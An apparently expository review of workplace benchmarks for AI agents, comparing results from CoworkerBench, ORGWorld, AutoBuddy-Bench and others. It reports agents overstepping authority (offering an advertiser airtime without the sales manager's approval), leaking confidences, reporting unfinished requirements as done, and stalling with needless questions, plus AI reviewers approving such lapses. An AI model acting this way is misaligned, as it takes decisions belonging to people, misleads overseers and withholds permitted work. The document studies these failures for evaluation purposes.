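Mollick (2026) describes a similar experience in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and it produced work that he thought would have taken people months. But the first version was accurate and joyless, and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model fixed each problem within minutes of a complaint but noticed none of them itself. This is one user's impression of one project, but it helps explain how the same model can impress an expert and still fall short of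 what Epoch expects from its staff.

Epoch's result makes agents look somewhat worse than they are, because Epoch removes tasks from the test once agents can do them. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task and now partly automates it in its daily work. The test also has only 11 tasks, so scoring 40 points higher on one of them raises a model's average by nearly 4 points. Fable 5.2's 17-point lead could therefore come from a handful of tasks.

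### A workday among simulated colleagues

Epoch's models worked alone. CoworkerBench gives the agent a job in a simulated organisation for one day, with colleagues played by a language model. The benchmark has 100 such days, covering 60 occupations and 482 colleagues in total. The agent starts without a task, with only a name, an address and a folder of the material a new employee would get. Work reaches it through email, chat and the calendar. The colleagues have their own goals and authority, and may pressure the agent or refuse to help it. The surrounding software decides when they act. Each of the agent's turns counts as 30 simulated seconds, however long the model takes, so slow models have as much time to meet deadlines as fast ones.

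Barres and colleagues wrote 566 checks for these days, an average of between five and six for each day. More than a quarter of the checks forbid something. Every check cites the place where the agent could have learned what to do, and a language model grades whether the agent passed. The agent passes a day only if it passes all of that day's checks.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best, passing 68.2% of days on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it passed 84.0% of days at least once but only 50.0% all three times. If every attempt had had the same 68.2% chance of passing, it would have passed only 32% of days all three times, so its failures were partly concentrated in certain days. But on about a third of the days, it passed on some attempts and failed on others. On half of those days, a failed attempt included something the agent should not have done.

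On one of these days, the agent was the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast had displaced a local show. The agent rebuilt the listings and told everyone who needed to know. In two of its three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had agreed. In one of those two, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

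Agents generally did the technical work well and had more trouble with the people around it.

| What the check covers | Passed, average of 11 models | Passed, three strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| Organisational matters other than discretion | 76.3% | 89.2% |
| Discretion and fairness to colleagues | 61.3% | 74.1% |

On 79% of the days that tested both kinds of difficulty and that the strongest agents failed, the agents had passed every technical check. The most common lapse in discretion was to reveal a secret while refusing to discuss it. For example, an agent that tells a colleague, "I can't discuss the Nordic business before the announcement," has revealed that there will be an announcement.

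With more time to reason, models failed to do something required 30% less often and failed to refrain from something 10% less often. Across 15 models, Epoch's index of general capability had a correlation of 0.30 with keeping confidences and 0.87 with all the other checks. The 0.30 rests on only 36 checks, so the next generation of models could easily change it, but for now a company can't assume that a more capable model will be better at keeping secrets.

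People also found these workdays hard. Barres and colleagues put 54 professionals in the agent's position, some with an AI assistant. Those working alone met 39.6% of the checks and passed 6.2% of the days. The average agent beat the professionals by 26 percentage points on technical checks and by 21 on most organisational ones, but by only 1 point on discretion, a difference that could be due to chance. The professionals were new to the company and worked against a clock that ran eight times faster than real time, so they would surely do better in their own jobs. But an agent's failure on one of these days doesn't show that a human newcomer would have done better in the same conditions.

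*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether an agent can manage several responsibilities at once. Each of its 56 simulated companies has nine business systems, a handbook and 15 colleagues. During a nine-hour day, the agent handles routine requests and also runs a project across departments, parts of which only its colleagues can complete. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), the handbook has 29 documents and new tasks can arrive during the day. Programs check the business results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything prohibited. A day counts as solved only if the agent met every responsibility and broke no rule.

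Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the 18 models, 13 solved fewer than 20%. With so few days, Fable's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 80%. If it is 69.6% and one day's result doesn't affect the next, Fable would solve all five days of a work week about 16% of the time.

The large differences between models may come from small differences in reliability. Suppose a day contains 20 responsibilities. An agent that handles each one correctly 98.2% of the time will have a perfect day about 70% of the time, while one that handles each correctly 92% of the time will have a perfect day only about 19% of the time. Many of the models that solved few days may therefore have done most of each day's work, but a manager would still have to find out which part had gone wrong.

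### Finding work that nobody assigned

Proactive work is work an agent finds and does without anyone telling it to. The agent has to find a possible task, judge whether someone wants it done, and then do it. Suppose the manager's inbox contains an email from the board's secretary asking for the churn report by Thursday. The agent has to find that email among hundreds of others and, before it starts on the report, check that the manager hasn't already sent it or asked a colleague to.

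Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *AutoBuddy*, measure these steps separately. Their benchmark, AutoBuddy-Bench, simulates six months at a company and contains 120 tasks that 44 employees owe to somebody. The agent reads one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files as they stood on a particular day and lists what that person still has to do. It then carries out each task in a separate session. A program compares the records before and after, so an agent can't pass just by claiming to have sent an email.

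The researchers ran 17 models three times each. These five show the different ways in which a proactive agent can go wrong.

| Model | Share of tasks found | Share of listed tasks that were wanted | Score for doing the tasks it found | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 91% | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 95% | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Grok-4.7 | 94% | 61% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
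| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 90% | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost most of its credit by failing to find half the tasks. The strongest models found nearly all the tasks but lost credit while doing them. They had the most trouble with business systems, where an agent has to change every record a policy covers and no others.

Grok-4.7 was poor at judging what the employee needed to do. About four in ten of the tasks it listed needed no action from the employee, mostly because someone had already dealt with the request. Across all the models, 60% of these unneeded tasks concerned a matter that was already settled, 28% came from a request addressed to a colleague, and the rest came from no request at all. These mistakes barely affect the overall score, because the agents carried out only the listed tasks that matched real ones.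 In an office, the agent would have carried out the unneeded tasks too. The teams that tried Team Agent found such help irritating, and a second answer to a settled question can also do damage if it contradicts the first.

GPT-6.1 Sol had the opposite problem. It found almost every task but stopped to ask a question in 41% of them, compared with 7% for Claude Opus 5.5. Often an agent saw two requests about the same account on the same day, took them for conflicting instructions and asked which to follow, when it should have done both. Nobody in the benchmark answers questions, and the agent already has permission for every change, so stopping always loses marks. Some of the questions might have been welcome in a real office, but on three tasks where GPT-6.1 Sol stopped every time, Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks every time, so an agent had enough information to finish those tasks without asking.

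All 120 tasks begin with a request or with something the company's own records show is due. Some valuable work begins with neither. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a homeowner wants to know whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. A good accountant would also have told her, without being asked, that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if the sale fell through and took longer than planned. The agent didn't mention this.

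### Where the tests agree

The best results range from under 8% to 82%, and the tests count success differently, so no single figure can measure how much of a job an agent can do.

| Test | What the agent is given | Who or what grades the work | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | People | 15.8% as good as a professional's (Claude Fable 5) |
| Epoch's November test | Tasks from Epoch's own work | People | 82% on average, with no task up to standard (Claude Fable 5.2) |
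| SWE-CoWork | 101 software assignments | Automatic tests | Fewer than 8% complete |
| CoworkerBench | 100 workdays | A language model with specific checks | 68.2% on a single attempt (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ORGWorld | 56 workdays | Programs | 69.6% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| AutoBuddy-Bench | 120 tasks to find and do | Programs | 0.70, with credit for partial work (Claude Opus 5.5) |

Agents complete a much larger share of the parts of a job than of whole jobs in every test with results for both. This explains how a model can seem excellent in a demonstration and still leave its owner with work to do most days.

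CoworkerBench and Epoch's tests also both found that judgement is a bigger obstacle than technical skill. The evidence from the other tests is more mixed. Many freelance projects failed because of poor workmanship, and in SWE-CoWork agents didn't produce complete software even when they were given complete requirements. Technical skill seems to be enough for everyday office tasks, but not yet for specialist design or large pieces of code.

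The top model differs from test to test. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on Epoch's tasks and in ORGWorld, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads in CoworkerBench and GDPx. A company choosing between them would learn more from trying both on a few dozen of its own past tasks than from any of these rankings.

### How far to trust the scores

Barres et al. acknowledge that their simulated colleagues may be more cooperative or more patient than real ones. They had three different models play the colleagues on 30 of the days and found no significant change in the agents' scores. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but all three were language models and may be similarly patient. ORGWorld's simulated colleagues are more limited because, according to Barres et al., they speak lines written in advance, which makes each day repeatable but leaves them unable to react to anything unforeseen. Some of Team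 Agent's real colleagues moved conversations to another channel because the agent made them uncomfortable, which neither kind of simulated colleague will do.

The way researchers choose tasks tends to lower scores. CoworkerBench generated 3,354 candidate days and kept 100, all of which at least one of four leading models had failed. It later scored three of those models and a newer version of the fourth. An ordinary workday is probably easier. Nobody has measured whether easier days would make up for less patient colleagues.

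Results can depend as much on the grader as on the tasks. To save money, the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge on the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. Spotting a fake bathroom picture requires opening the 3D file in the right program and inspecting it, and an AI that can't do this well when making the picture can't do it well as a judge. GDPval's automated grader is closer to human graders, agreeing with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than they agree with each other.

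Judging was easier in CoworkerBench because people had already specified what the judge should look for. The judge's verdict matched that of two human reviewers on 142 of 150 attempts (94.7%). It passed the other eight, which the reviewers had failed, so the published scores may be slightly too high.

Models did much worse without the checks. Barres and colleagues gave five models records of the agents' days and asked only whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to 22% to 38% of the days that the agent had failed. When they missed a lapse, they usually didn't mention it or described it and approved the day anyway. They read the two days with the unauthorised offer to the advertiser 30 times in total and approved every time. Fable 5.2 noticed that the sales manager hadn't replied, but reasoned that scheduling the slot was up to the programming director. This is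 another reason to tell a reviewing model who is allowed to decide what.

### Which abilities fail

In CoworkerBench, the strongest agents failed mainly by exceeding their authority and revealing confidences. In SWE-CoWork, they lost track of requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the colleague responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents often didn't ask again. They also left features incomplete even after learning what was needed, and 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests. Agents also misjudged when to ask. GPT-6.1 Sol asked too often in AutoBuddy-Bench, and the agent at the television station didn't wait for an answer when it should have.

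Epoch's tests suggest that an agent needs taste, as well as the six abilities, to lower supervision time. An agent can understand the request, respect its limits, finish the work and report it honestly, and still not see that the chart is cluttered or the idea is stale. The owner then has to spend time supplying the taste, which is hard to write down as a rule for the next task.

Other causes are harder to tell apart. When an agent offers airtime without approval, it may never have opened the contract that forbids this, or it may have read the contract and gone ahead anyway. CoworkerBench classes both as overstepping. Better search would help in the first case, and a check just before the agent sends the offer would help in the second. In half of its failures in BARC-Bench, GPT-6 Astra found the restriction and still broke it, so better search alone probably wouldn't be enough.

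The scores also measure the model and its harness together. The Remote Labor Index gave each family of models a different harness, along with the agent that criticises drafts. On CoworkerBench, Devin, a commercial software agent, ran Claude Opus 5.5 in its own harness and passed 35.0% of the days. In AM-Bench, the choice of harness more than doubled how often agents asked questions, so a low score may be due to the harness, which a product team can change without waiting for a new model.

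Memory has little effect on any of these results. CoworkerBench's agents work for a single day, AutoBuddy-Bench clears the agent's records before each day, and Epoch gave the models one attempt with no feedback. In these tests, as in WorkWorlds and OfficeTown, an agent that learned from a correction would score no better than one that repeated its mistake every week.
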